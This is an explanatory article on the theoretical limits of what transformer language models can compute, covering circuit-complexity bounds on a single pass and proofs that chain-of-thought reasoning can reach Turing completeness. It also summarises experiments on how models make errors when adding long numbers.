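# Theoretical limits on what language models can reliably reason about

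## What it means to say that a language model has a limit

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes how probable each possible next fragment is, given the text so far. Other software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Chatbots and coding assistants work this way. Some theorists have argued in several ways that such systems must fail at some reasoning, whatever their size and training, and others have answered with proofs that support the opposite conclusion. The two sides can easily misunderstand each other, because "a language model cannot do this" may refer to one run of the network, to the text that thousands of runs produce, or to any computer at all.

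### How a model produces text

The fragments, called tokens, are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or short runs of digits. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens. The tokenizer for OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, splits a long number into groups of three digits from the left, so 1234567 reaches the model as 123, 456 and 7. A model's vocabulary, the list of all tokens it can read or write, usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries.

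Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. In each layer every position in the text gathers information from earlier positions, an operation called attention, and then transforms what it has gathered. One run of the network over the text so far is a single pass, and it yields one next token. The pass ends with a score z for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

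pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here T is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) use a toy vocabulary of four tokens with scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1, the tokens' probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Halving the temperature raises the top token's probability to 0.869, and doubling it lowers that probability to 0.453. The software then samples, drawing one token at random according to these probabilities. At temperature 1, it draws a token other than the top one more than a third of the time. Temperature zero is the conventional name for greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the top token instead of sampling.

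The pass itself is deterministic, so the same weights (the numbers set by training), text and details of the arithmetic produce the same scores. Hydari and Iqbal think it imprecise to call a model inherently stochastic, because the randomness enters with the draw, and even the draw comes from a pseudo-random generator that produces the same sequence when restarted from the same seed.

In practice, greedy decoding can still give different text from one run to the next, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces the variation to rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of a long sum affects its last digits, and that order depends partly on how many requests the server is processing together. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in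 the last digit can change which one ranks higher. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed only the routine that computes attention and found that the generated text changed on 39 to 55 percent of prompts.

One changed token can affect the rest of the output because the software appends it to the text, which the model processes on every later pass. With 50,000 possible tokens at each step, the text could continue in about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different ways over the next twenty tokens.

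A chain of thought uses the same loop. The model writes tokens before its answer and reads them back as input, so it can use them for intermediate work. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) defines a chain of thought as the repeated application of a function that takes a string and returns a single token, which is added to the string before the next step. The number of steps, f(n), can depend on the input length n. In the paper's mathematics, the text can grow without bound, but a real model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can read at once. The paper gives 256,000 tokens as an example.

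### Running time, circuits and growing inputs

Most of the proofs use complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how fast the work grows as the input gets longer. An algorithm's running time is the number of elementary steps it takes, as a function of the input length n. Schoolbook addition of two n-digit numbers takes roughly n column steps, while trying every subset of n objects takes 2ⁿ trials.

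Theorists define a "step" precisely using the Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite table of rules and a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time on an endless tape. It is slow and simple but can carry out any algorithm. A system is Turing-complete if it can imitate every Turing machine, given unlimited memory and time. The class P contains the problems that a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps polynomial in n, such as n² or n³, and theorists usually treat these problems as the feasible ones.

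Circuits are a better match for a transformer. A circuit is a network of logic gates without loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. Since a circuit has a fixed number of input wires, theorists study families of circuits, with one circuit for each input length and a simple rule for constructing it. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve if they may use majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Without majority gates, such circuits can solve only the problems in a smaller class, AC0.

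A transformer resembles such a family because a longer text makes its computation wider but leaves the number of layers the same. Merrill and Sabharwal used this fixed depth in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) to prove that a single pass lies inside TC0 for transformers whose internal numbers carry on the order of log n bits, and Chiang extended the result to far higher precision in *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024). TC0 lies inside P, but as Kolaitis and Sengupta point out, nobody has proved that the two classes differ. Many statements about what a single pass cannot do therefore rest on an unproved but widely held assumption. A typical example, from *Let Me Think!* (2025), is deciding whether a chain of links connects two points in a network. An ordinary program can do this quickly, but a single pass probably cannot do it for a large network.

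All these classes describe growing inputs, and the distinctions between them vanish at any fixed size. There are only finitely many inputs of a given length, so a very shallow circuit could hold a table of every right answer. For sums of two 20-digit numbers, the table would need about 10⁴⁰ entries. A theorem excludes only a family of circuits that stays reasonably small as the input grows, so it can guarantee failure at some length without giving the length.

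Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove a result of this form about adding up a long list of long numbers in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*. If the number of layers and the number of bits in each internal value are fixed, the network will add up some list wrongly, even if its width grows as any polynomial. The theorem doesn't establish whether that list has fifty numbers or more than any context window could hold, so showing that an actual product fails requires a measurement.

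### Three claims, and one sum

"The model cannot do it" covers at least three different claims.

A claim that a language model has a limit can mean one of three things. The strongest is that a task is inexpressible, meaning that no setting of the weights in a given model design computes it, so more data or better training would not help. A claim of unreliability is about one trained model, which gets the task right on some occasions and wrong on others. A claim of unavoidable error is that every model fails on some task, but the task may be different for each model, so we can't conclude anything about a particular task from it.

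Everyday words obscure these differences. In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) sort failures into fundamental ones, limitations tied to particular applications, and unstable performance. They count cognitive biases among the fundamental failures and trace them partly to the training text and to the human ratings used in training. Different text and ratings might remove a failure that comes from these sources, so "fundamental" in their sense is much weaker than "inexpressible".

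Adding two long numbers illustrates the contrast. The sum of 4,728 and 3,271 is 7,999. Raising the last digit of the second number by one makes the sum 8,000, which changes every digit. A model writes its answer from left to right, so before it writes the first digit, it has to determine whether a carry from the last column will reach the first.

Feng and colleagues prove that addition is expressible by a transformer. If it were not, the model would add some pair of numbers wrongly at every setting of its weights, and retraining could only change which pairs it got wrong. They show that some transformer of fixed depth and width adds two numbers of any length, token by token, provided that the precision of its internal arithmetic grows with the logarithm of the input length. (They regard ordinary 32-bit arithmetic as matching inputs of around 100,000 tokens.) Even with a constant number of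 bits, a network is sufficient if its width grows with the square of the input length. The proof constructs suitable weights but does not show that training will find them.

Training had not produced reliable addition of long numbers in the models that Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google tested in *AI-rithmetic* (2026). The team asked each model to add random pairs of numbers, with a hundred pairs at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Every model working without a code tool fell well short of perfect accuracy as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates describe a past generation, and the kinds of error are more instructive. In a misalignment, the model adds as though one number had shifted sideways by a few places. In a close carry error, it carries a one when the column comes to 9, or fails to carry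 when the column comes to 10. Together, these two kinds account for 87.9 percent of the mistakes of Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4 percent of those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9 percent of those of GPT-5.

This is unreliability, and part of it looks like chance. Bie and colleagues modelled each close carry as an independent coin flip with error probability p, so a sum with n close carries is correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For sums with exactly fifteen close carries, this coin-flip model predicted the position of the first error quite well, and it was most accurate for Gemma 3 27B. Several other language models made fewer errors at the last close carry than it predicted.

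Other errors follow a pattern. GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, which is when its tokenizer leaves no short group of digits at the end. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compares three checkpoints, or saved versions of a model in training. They got 96.8 to 100 percent of sums right when a carry ran across every digit, but only 65.6 to 73.8 percent when the digits merely suggested a long carry. An error that depends on the digits may well recur when the model tries the same sum again. The Google figures don't show how often that happens, because they measure variation across different sums, not across repeated attempts at the same sum.

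How well a model adds is not evidence for or against the claim that language models must make some errors. If the claim is true, even a model that added perfectly would be wrong about something else, perhaps about whether a particular computer program ever stops.

### The model, its written steps and the system around it

A claim about a limit must also specify whether it applies to the bare model or to the model with a chain of thought. The bare model answers directly, so when asked for a sum, it has a single pass to choose the first token. A model with a chain of thought can work through the columns from the right, note each carry, and copy out the result at the end. Each pass then requires little computation, but there are many more passes, and each can go wrong. It is not always clear which of the two an experiment tested. For example, Bie and colleagues told the models to write only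 the answer, but some of those models produce intermediate reasoning before they reply.

A system is a model together with software that gives it tools, stores its notes, and may run it several times. Hydari and Iqbal describe a cycle in which the software parses the model's output into an action, the outside world returns an observation, and the software adds both to the record it uses to build the next prompt. For a long sum, the obvious action is to run a line of code. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better with code execution than without it. The remaining errors were of a different kind, since the model sometimes did not use the tool or copied its result wrongly.

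The fixed depth of the network limits what a bare model can do in a single pass. This limit does not apply to a chain of thought, because the number of passes can grow with the problem. The context window still limits a model that writes out its steps, though a system can keep its notes in files and load them a part at a time. Accumulating errors matter most in long chains and in systems, because both involve many steps. To counter these errors, a system can repeat a step or pass it to a verifier, a procedure that checks a step or an answer and can reject it. Repetition helps little against correlated errors, which recur at every attempt. No bare model, chain of thought or system can answer questions that no program can decide, because a system's tools are programs too.

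Even the test software can impose a limit that looks like the model's own. Verma ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 1,319 school mathematics problems and varied only the cap on how many tokens it could write. It scored 0.08 percent with a cap of 8 tokens and 93.18 percent with a cap of 1,024. In a separate run with reasoning mode switched on and a cap of 256, the reasoning used up all the tokens before an answer appeared, and accuracy was 8.4 percent.

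The main positions in the dispute concern different items on this list. Some complexity theorists hold that a single pass is too shallow for problems whose steps depend on one another. Others hold that a model that writes out its steps can in principle compute anything a Turing machine can. Another position, based on computability theory, is that every model must make some errors. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that a small chance of error at each token compounds until a long answer is almost certain to fail; the coin-flip model of carrying is a version of his formula. A more recent argument is that an agent (a model acting through tools) must fail at tasks that require more computation than it spends on them. Defenders of long chains of steps reply that checking and repetition can remove errors faster than new steps introduce them.

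## The view that a single pass is too shallow for some reasoning

A network with 80 layers performs 80 rounds of computation to produce each token, however long the question is. Some questions appear to need more rounds as they grow, because each step uses the result of the previous one. A model that has to answer such a question without intermediate tokens should therefore fail beyond some length. Since 2019, theorists have formalized this intuition in theorems whose strength depends on their assumptions about attention and the precision of the numbers inside the network.

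### Why layers behave like a fixed-depth circuit

An attention layer runs several heads in parallel. For each position, a head scores the positions it can read, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted average of the numbers stored at those positions. The usual conversion is softmax, the same formula that turns token scores into probabilities. The layer then combines the heads' results with the numbers the position already held.

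*The Parallelism Tradeoff* translates such a layer into gates. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that every number in the network has at most c log n bits, where n is the number of input tokens and c is a constant. Only nᶜ different strings of that length exist, so a table of polynomial size can hold the result of a small calculation for every possible input, and a circuit three gates deep can look up the right entry. Such tables can score a pair of positions, multiply a weight by a stored number, and combine the heads. They cannot compute the averages, because a sum over n positions has far too many possible inputs, but majority gates can add n numbers in a fixed depth. A network of d layers therefore becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2s)d, where s is the depth of one such addition. This depth does not depend on n, so the whole pass stays inside TC0.

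The proof works for any rule that converts scores into weights, but it requires each elementary operation to use only a logarithmic amount of memory, so that no single operation can contain a heavy computation. It also gives a simple procedure that prints the circuit for each n. Without such a procedure, a circuit family could have the answers to undecidable questions built in, one for each input length, and a comparison with ordinary algorithms would mean little.

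Transformers train efficiently at large scale because so much of their computation happens in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that this parallelism also causes the limit, and that any equally parallel design would probably face similar restrictions.

### Parity, brackets and hard attention

The first limits concerned a simpler kind of attention, called hard attention, in which a head puts all its weight on the single highest-scoring position. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proved that a hard-attention transformer with a fixed number of layers and heads fails at two simple problems once the input is long enough. The first is parity, which means deciding whether a string of bits contains an even number of 1s. Evaluating a statement with many nested negations is the same problem. The second is deciding whether round and square brackets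 match, as they do in ([]) but not in ([)].

For any given network, the proof constructs inputs that the network must misclassify. A head attends only to its top-scoring position, so fixing a few input bits at high-scoring values can keep nearly all the others from affecting the head's output. Hahn shows that a suitable choice of bits does this for every head in the first layer at once. Each head then depends on a bounded number of free bits, so Hahn can replace the first layer with a simple function of those bits and repeat the argument on the next layer. After the last layer, perhaps a tenth of the bits are fixed, and the answer depends on at most c of the rest, where c doesn't depend on the string's length. Flipping any other free bit changes the parity but not the network's answer, so on long strings the network does no better than chance.

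Hahn assumes nothing about precision or about what the network computes at each position, but the method works only on problems where no small set of symbols determines the answer. It does not apply to checking whether a string is all 1s, for example, because one head can find a 0 if there is one. As *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) notes, the method is a variant of the one Furst, Saxe and Sipser used in 1984 to prove that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity.

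In *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers*, Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022) made the connection to circuits exact by proving that every problem a hard-attention transformer solves lies in AC0. Under hard attention, each head copies the contents of one position, so after k layers with H heads each, a position holds information from at most (H + 1)ᵏ places in the text. Recording those symbols and their positions takes a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the text. A fixed-depth circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can then look up the scores, find the leftmost maximum and copy its contents. The 1984 proof excludes parity and majority from AC0, so these transformers cannot solve either problem, and this limit does not depend on any conjecture.

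Practical transformers avoid this limit because their attention heads can average across positions. A head that averages the values at all positions tied for the top score can compute majority, which means determining whether the input has more 1s than 0s. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) showed that floating-point transformers with this kind of attention fall within TC0, and Merrill and Sabharwal then extended the bound to every form of attention at logarithmic precision.

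For ordinary soft attention, where every position gets some weight, Hahn could prove only a weaker result. If the network's internal functions are smooth, changing one of n symbols changes the final activations by at most order 1/n. The probabilities the network assigns to "even" and "odd" therefore get closer as the string grows. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, showed that a network can still be right every time. They built a transformer with two layers and two heads that recognises parity at any length. Its first layer averages over the whole string to get k/n, the share of 1s, and marks position k. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and the other to even ones, and the difference between their outputs shows whether k is odd or even. The transformer correctly classified all test strings, which were up to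 1,000 bits long.

The margin between the two answers shrinks with length, as Hahn's lemma requires. Layer normalisation, a rescaling step in standard transformers, can restore the network's confidence to any level if one omits the small constant that software adds for numerical stability. A realistic transformer can therefore express parity, but Chiang and Cholak found, as others had before them, that transformers did not learn it in practice. Their trained networks even had trouble telling whether a string begins with a 1, because a head's focus on one position weakens as the text gets longer. Multiplying the attention scores by log n, where n is the length of the text, fixed that problem.

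Precision affects these bounds as much as attention does. Computer chips store each number in a constant number of bits, often 16 or 32, whatever the length of the text. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, this constant precision lowers the bound from TC0 to AC0 and prevents a head from spreading its weight evenly over an ever longer text. Even weights over n tokens must be near 1/n, which rounds to zero once n is large enough. In *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026) determine exactly what one such constant-precision design can compute. The design is the original transformer, which has a separate component for reading the input, but without information about token positions. Once a running total is large enough, adding another small number leaves it unchanged after rounding, so the network can count only up to a cap. It can detect that a text contains exactly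 five a's, but not that a's outnumber b's.

Neither idealisation fits a real network perfectly. Sixteen bits can number 65,536 positions, so assuming logarithmic precision seems reasonable for texts of about that length but too generous for much longer ones. Given the bound in *Transformers in Uniform TC0*, no realistic increase in precision would remove the limit.

### Following five objects through a list of swaps

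TC0 is a fairly rich class that includes parity and majority. Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer that can execute any TC0 circuit written out in its prompt. A task that a single pass cannot do must therefore involve more than counting.

Suppose five cups stand in a row in the order A B C D E, and each instruction in a list swaps the cups at two positions: 1 and 3, then 2 and 5, then 1 and 2, then 3 and 5. The order becomes C B A D E, then C E A D B, then E C A D B, and finally E C B D A. The problem is to give the final order after n swaps. A person would keep the current order in mind and update it after each swap, which takes n steps in sequence.

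With two cups, only the number of swaps matters, so the problem is parity again. With three, the order matters too. Swapping positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3 turns A B C into B C A, while the same swaps in the opposite order give C A B. With three or four cups, the problem can still be broken down into a fixed number of counting problems, but with five, no such breakdown exists.

A parallel computer can still do this in far fewer than n steps. Two consecutive swaps combine into one reordering, and five objects have only 120 reorderings, so a table with 14,400 entries can merge any two reorderings into one. If the computer merges the whole list in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, and so on, 1,024 swaps take ten rounds. The number of rounds grows only with log n, but a fixed-depth circuit cannot add any rounds as n grows.

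NC1 is the class of problems that circuits of logarithmic depth and polynomial size can solve when each gate takes at most two inputs. It contains all of TC0. David Barrington proved in 1986 that tracking five objects through a list of swaps is among the hardest problems in NC1, so a fixed-depth majority circuit for it would yield fixed-depth majority circuits for the entire class. Most theorists believe that no such circuits exist, which would make NC1 larger than TC0. If they are right, a fixed-depth transformer cannot track five objects through arbitrarily long lists of swaps in a single pass.

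Hahn explains why a proof is so hard to get, using the example of evaluating Boolean formulas, which are nested expressions made of "and", "or" and "not". Like swap tracking, this is one of the hardest problems in NC1. Proving that soft-attention transformers cannot do it perfectly would separate TC0 from NC1, which would settle a major open problem in complexity theory. So although a single pass is proven to be contained in TC0, its inability to track swaps remains a widely supported conjecture.

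Ruling out some other problems requires only a weaker assumption. Merrill and Sabharwal list solving systems of linear equations, deciding whether a given grammar generates a given string, and checking whether a set of if-then rules is consistent. These are among the hardest problems in P, so ruling them out requires only that TC0 differs from P. This is safer than assuming that TC0 differs from NC1, because TC0 could equal NC1 and still be smaller than P.

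Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, derive similar limits from how little memory it takes to compute a transformer's output. A program needs to store only a few counters and partial sums if it recomputes lower-layer values each time it uses them. For any fixed number of layers, this memory grows only with the logarithm of the prompt length. Most theorists believe that a machine with so little memory cannot always determine whether some chain of permitted steps leads from a starting point to a goal, unless it is also allowed to guess each next step correctly. If they are right (L ≠ NL), a transformer of fixed depth must fail on some instance of this problem. Peng and colleagues offer this as a partial explanation of the errors that Dziri and colleagues had measured on multi-step puzzles.

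### Composing two functions in one layer

Peng and colleagues also proved a limit that doesn't depend on any conjecture, but it applies only to a single layer. A prompt lists n facts such as "the mother of John is Helen" and n facts such as "Helen is a doctor", and then asks for the profession of John's mother. Answering requires applying one function to the result of another. Finding someone's grandparent has the same form, with "parent of" applied twice.

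The proof recasts the prompt as a conversation among three people. Grace knows who everyone's mother is, Faye knows everyone's profession, and Xavier has to answer the question about John. Faye and Grace may send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace can tell him that the mother is Helen. Faye does not know that the question depends on Helen, so her message has to cover everyone's profession. If each of n people can have any of n professions, there are nⁿ possible lists, and telling them apart takes n log₂ n bits. If Faye sends fewer, at least two lists produce the same message, and Xavier cannot tell which answer is right when he is asked about an entry on which they differ.

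A single attention layer leaves Faye in this position. At the token for John, each head returns a weighted average, which is one sum over tokens divided by another. Faye's share of the tokens contributes d numbers to the upper sum and one number to the lower, where d is the number of values that a head returns. If each number has p bits and there are H heads, she sends H(d + 1)p bits in total. The layer must therefore get some questions wrong whenever

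H(d + 1)p < n log n

For lists and questions drawn at random, the error rate is at least R / (3n log n), where R is the right-hand side minus the left.

For example, a layer with 96 heads, each returning 128 numbers of 16 bits, transmits 198,144 bits. The inequality holds once the lists cover about 14,350 people. With 30,000 people, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18.5 percent. This minimum never exceeds one third, however long the lists become.

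An attention head scores all positions at once, so it cannot first retrieve Helen's name and then use that name to choose a profession. A second layer can use the name that the first retrieved, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their argument does not hold for more than one layer. Current models have dozens of layers, as Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* notes. A model can also avoid the problem by writing down "Helen" before it answers. The bottleneck is not unique to attention, since *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) extends the argument to a single layer of a state-space model, a rival design that updates a running summary as it processes the text.

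An unconditional result for several layers followed at the end of the same year. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) concerns decoder-only transformers, the type behind current chatbots, in which each position can read only itself and earlier positions. It proves that a decoder with L layers cannot carry out L function compositions in sequence whenever

Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where n measures the size of the input. (The theorem also requires L to be small compared with n, at most about log log n.) An unconditional bound for encoders, in which every position can read every other, would imply a breakthrough in circuit theory. The proof avoids that obstacle because information in a decoder flows only one way, and whatever the network computes at an early position cannot take account of the text that comes later.

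This is the strongest theorem for the pessimists' view, since it covers any fixed depth and needs no conjecture. However, if the product Hdp is 200,000, the condition requires n to be nearly 10⁸⁵ for one layer and about 10¹³⁵⁷ for two. The theorem shows that any fixed depth is insufficient once n is large enough, but it does not rule out success on any prompt that a person could write.

### Short inputs, deep networks and blank tokens

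The obvious objection is that real prompts are short and real networks are deep. Merrill and Sabharwal accept this for small n, and Peng and colleagues describe complexity results of this kind as "mere warnings". Peng told Quanta Magazine that the problems can grow too, so a larger model that solves harder problems will still fail on even larger ones. That is true, but it is unclear whether anyone will ever pose those larger problems.

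For swap tracking, the objection is largely right. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer can recognise every regular language if its number of layers grows in proportion to log n. Regular languages include every task that amounts to tracking which of a fixed, finite set of states something is in, such as which of 120 possible orders five cups are in. The same depth is enough to decide whether two points in a network are connected. Each doubling of the input adds only a constant number of layers, so a moderately deep transformer can handle long inputs. A list of 256,000 swaps takes 18 rounds of merging in pairs. If each round needs three layers, 54 layers are enough for a list that would fill a large context window.

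The existence of such weights doesn't guarantee that training will find them. In experiments on regular languages, *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* found that the depth transformers needed to train successfully closely matched the depth the theory requires. Too few layers can therefore cause failures on inputs of ordinary size, and adding layers can remedy them.

The case for a practical limit is stronger for problems that nobody knows how to shorten. Take a logic circuit with 5,000 gates, each of which may draw its inputs from any earlier gates. Its description fits easily into a prompt. Evaluating such circuits is among the hardest problems in P, and most theorists believe that no general method can compress the work into a number of rounds that grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem. If the longest chain of dependent gates contains thousands of gates, there is no known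 way for a 100-layer network to produce the answer in one pass. No theorem rules this out at this particular size, but storing a table of all the answers would be impractical because the table would grow exponentially with the number of input bits. Similarly, the memory argument of Peng and colleagues has force only for tasks whose depth exceeds log N, where N is the length of the prompt.

Padding, which means adding blank tokens after the question, gives a single pass more positions on which to work in parallel. This may help with problems inside TC0, but a polynomial number of blanks cannot take a fixed-depth network beyond that class. The padded input's length is still polynomial in n, so Merrill and Sabharwal's construction still yields a circuit of polynomial size and fixed depth. Additional tokens lengthen the chain of dependent steps only when their content comes from earlier passes.

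## The view that written steps make a model a universal computer

A model that writes down the order of the cups after every swap needs only the last order it wrote and the next swap to work out the new order, so it does not have to follow the whole list in one pass. Because each pass builds on the results of earlier ones, a network with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can perform up to 100,000 rounds of computation in sequence. On this view, the depth limit applies only when a model must answer immediately, and a model with no limit on how much it writes can carry out any algorithm.

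### How power grows with the number of steps

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, measured what a chain of thought adds as a function of its length. They write CoT(t(n)) for the set of problems that some transformer solves with t(n) written steps on inputs of length n, and they prove that

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

TIME(t(n)) contains the problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t(n) steps, and SPACE(s(n)) those it can solve with about s(n) cells of working memory. The left half means that t(n) tokens are enough for the model to do anything a Turing machine does in t(n) steps. The right half is an upper limit on what the model can solve, because a Turing machine can simulate it by storing the tokens written so far and using a little extra memory to recompute each pass. There is also a limit based on time.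 The model makes n + t(n) passes, each over at most n + t(n) positions, so a Turing machine can do the same work in roughly (n + t(n))² steps.

If the number of written steps grows only as log n, where n is the input length (about 17 steps for 100,000 tokens), a transformer can solve only problems in L, the class solvable in logarithmic memory. Unless L = NL, such a transformer cannot always decide whether a path of one-way links connects one point in a network to another. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which so few steps would help.

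*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tightens this upper bound further. Ten binary tokens can form only 1,024 different chains, and in general there are only polynomially many possible chains of about log n tokens. A circuit can therefore try them all in parallel and keep the one in which every token matches what the model would have written, adding only a fixed amount of depth. The model thus stays inside AC0 at constant precision, and inside TC0 at logarithmic precision if it stores numbers without an exponent.

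With a number of steps proportional to n, the model can recognise every regular language by writing one state for each symbol it has read. This includes the cup problem, which is probably beyond a single pass. With n² steps, the model can search a network for a connection between two points. With any polynomial number of steps, transformers of this type solve exactly the problems in P, including linear equations and systems of if-then rules. Merrill and Sabharwal describe this as the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. They concede that running a large model a polynomial number of times is probably impractical. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, n² steps would require 100 million passes.

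The results showing what these models can compute assume an idealised transformer in which numbers have logarithmic precision, each head spreads its weight evenly over the top-scoring positions, and a position can read earlier positions but not itself. Each layer must also be able to normalise a chosen part of its input, which standard transformers cannot do. The upper limits on what the models can compute also hold for ordinary attention, and they don't need the assumptions about normalisation or about a position not reading itself.

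### Simulating a Turing machine

A language model can only add to its text, so it can't overwrite symbols the way a Turing machine does on its tape. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore have the model log each change to the tape instead of keeping a copy of it. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction its head moved. A given machine has finitely many states, symbols and moves, so the number of different tokens is finite.

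A simplified example is a machine that keeps adding 1 to a binary number. The number 1011 is in cells 1 to 4, and the head starts on cell 4. The head moves left, turning each 1 into a 0, until it finds a 0 and turns it into a 1. It then moves back to the right to start the next addition. The first three tokens record "wrote 0, moved left", "wrote 0, moved left" and "wrote 1, moved right". The tape now holds 1100, but the prompt still contains 1011. Before the model can write the fourth token, it has to work out which symbol is under the head.

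Kolaitis and Sengupta break this down into three operations. The model first adds up the recorded moves. Starting from cell 4, two moves left and one move right put the head on cell 3. The model then finds the most recent step at which the head was on cell 3, which was the second step. Finally, it reads the symbol recorded at that step, a 0, rather than the outdated 1 in the prompt. (In the formal construction, the input has its own read-only tape, and a working cell that the head has never visited counts as blank.) The feedforward part of the network, which works on one position at a time, then looks up the machine's rule for this state and symbol and produces the next token.

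Adding up the moves is awkward because attention computes averages. At token i, a head can obtain the machine's position h only as the fraction h/i, so the same cell has a different value at every token. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by also computing 1/i and forming the vector (h/i, 1/i). Layer normalisation rescales the vector to a fixed length, which removes i and leaves a direction that depends only on h. Cell 3, for example, gives the direction of (3, 1) at both token 12 and token 2,000. The inner product of two such vectors, scaled to length one, equals 1 only when both represent the same cell. An attention head can therefore locate the earlier visits to a cell, and an extra term in the attention score makes it select the latest.

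The simulation takes one token per machine step, plus the tokens of the output. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) implemented a similar construction in software. Their program translates a Turing machine's rules directly into transformer weights, without training, and they checked the resulting networks on randomly chosen machines.

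### One logic gate per token

Li and colleagues simulate circuits instead of Turing machines. Each written token is the output of one gate, either 0 or 1. The positional encoding, which marks each token's place in the text, also contains the type of the next gate and the numbers of the two gates that feed it. Attention fetches the outputs of those two gates, the feedforward part combines them, and the network writes the result. A transformer with fixed depth and constant precision can evaluate any circuit of T gates in about T tokens this way, if its width grows with log n. The circuit with 5,000 gates, which no known method can evaluate in a single pass, takes about 5,000 tokens.

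This construction builds the wiring diagram into the network, so it is non-uniform, meaning that each input length needs its own set of position codes. It shows how much sequential work can be done in T tokens, but it does not give one network that works at every length. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction does give such a network for a given machine, within its idealised arithmetic.

Li and colleagues also tested whether training can find such solutions. They trained transformers from scratch on four tasks: adding numbers modulo a fixed number, combining rearrangements of five objects, repeatedly squaring a number modulo a prime, and evaluating circuits. Only the first is known to be easy to do in parallel. In the basic setting, the network learned from final answers alone. In the chain-of-thought setting, it also learned to write the intermediate results and could read them back. A third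 setting, called "hint", controlled for the extra information that a chain of thought gives the network to learn from. It used the same intermediate results as training targets but did not let the network read them.

Without a chain of thought, accuracy on rearrangements of five objects stayed at about 20 percent for most of training, the rate for guessing a number between 1 and 5. With a chain of thought, the networks solved the task well. One layer was enough for repeated squaring once the network could write its steps. Shallow networks with hints did well on modular addition at moderate lengths, as the theory predicts for a task inside TC0, though a chain of thought was more accurate on long inputs. The advantage on the other three tasks therefore came from the networks reading their results back, not just from the additional training signal. Li and colleagues use the same theory to explain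 an older finding by Wei and colleagues that a model that wrote a row of dots before its answer did no better than one that answered directly.

The conditions in these experiments were favourable. The researchers designed the steps by hand, supplied them for every training example, and tested each network at the input length it had trained on.

### What the proofs of universality assume

If a model may write any number of steps, simulating a Turing machine makes transformers Turing-complete, though undecidable questions remain out of reach.

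Pérez, Barceló and Marinković published an early proof in 2021, *Attention is Turing Complete*. Ahvonen and colleagues note that it relies on rational numbers of arbitrary precision, attention that averages over the top-scoring positions, and information about token positions. A number of unlimited precision can hold any amount of information, but no chip supports unlimited precision. The position codes include i, 1/i and 1/i² for each position i. Merrill and Sabharwal object that layer normalisation prevents a transformer from representing a number that grows without bound, as i does. Pérez and colleagues pointed out that with fixed precision, or without position codes, their transformers cannot distinguish two words that contain the same proportions of each token, such as ab and aabb.

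Later proofs remove some of these assumptions but usually add others. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) keeps both the precision and the number of parameters constant and lets only the context window grow. It treats the window as a queue. In each pass, an attention head reads the oldest token, the network writes a new token at the end, and the oldest one drops out. Each token carries a tape symbol and the machine's state, so the window always holds the whole tape, arranged in a circle. A network with a single layer and a single head can do this. For a longer tape, only the position codes change, according to a simple formula.

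They also show that, when the window is at least as long as the input, a window of s(n) tokens gives such a transformer exactly the power of a Turing machine with s(n) cells of tape. The window therefore has to grow only with the memory a task needs, not with its running time. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing crates, a program needs to remember only the current layout, while theorists believe that the search for a solution can take more than polynomial time. However, the tape has to go round the queue repeatedly, so a machine that runs for a million steps on 1,000 cells may require on the order of a billion tokens.

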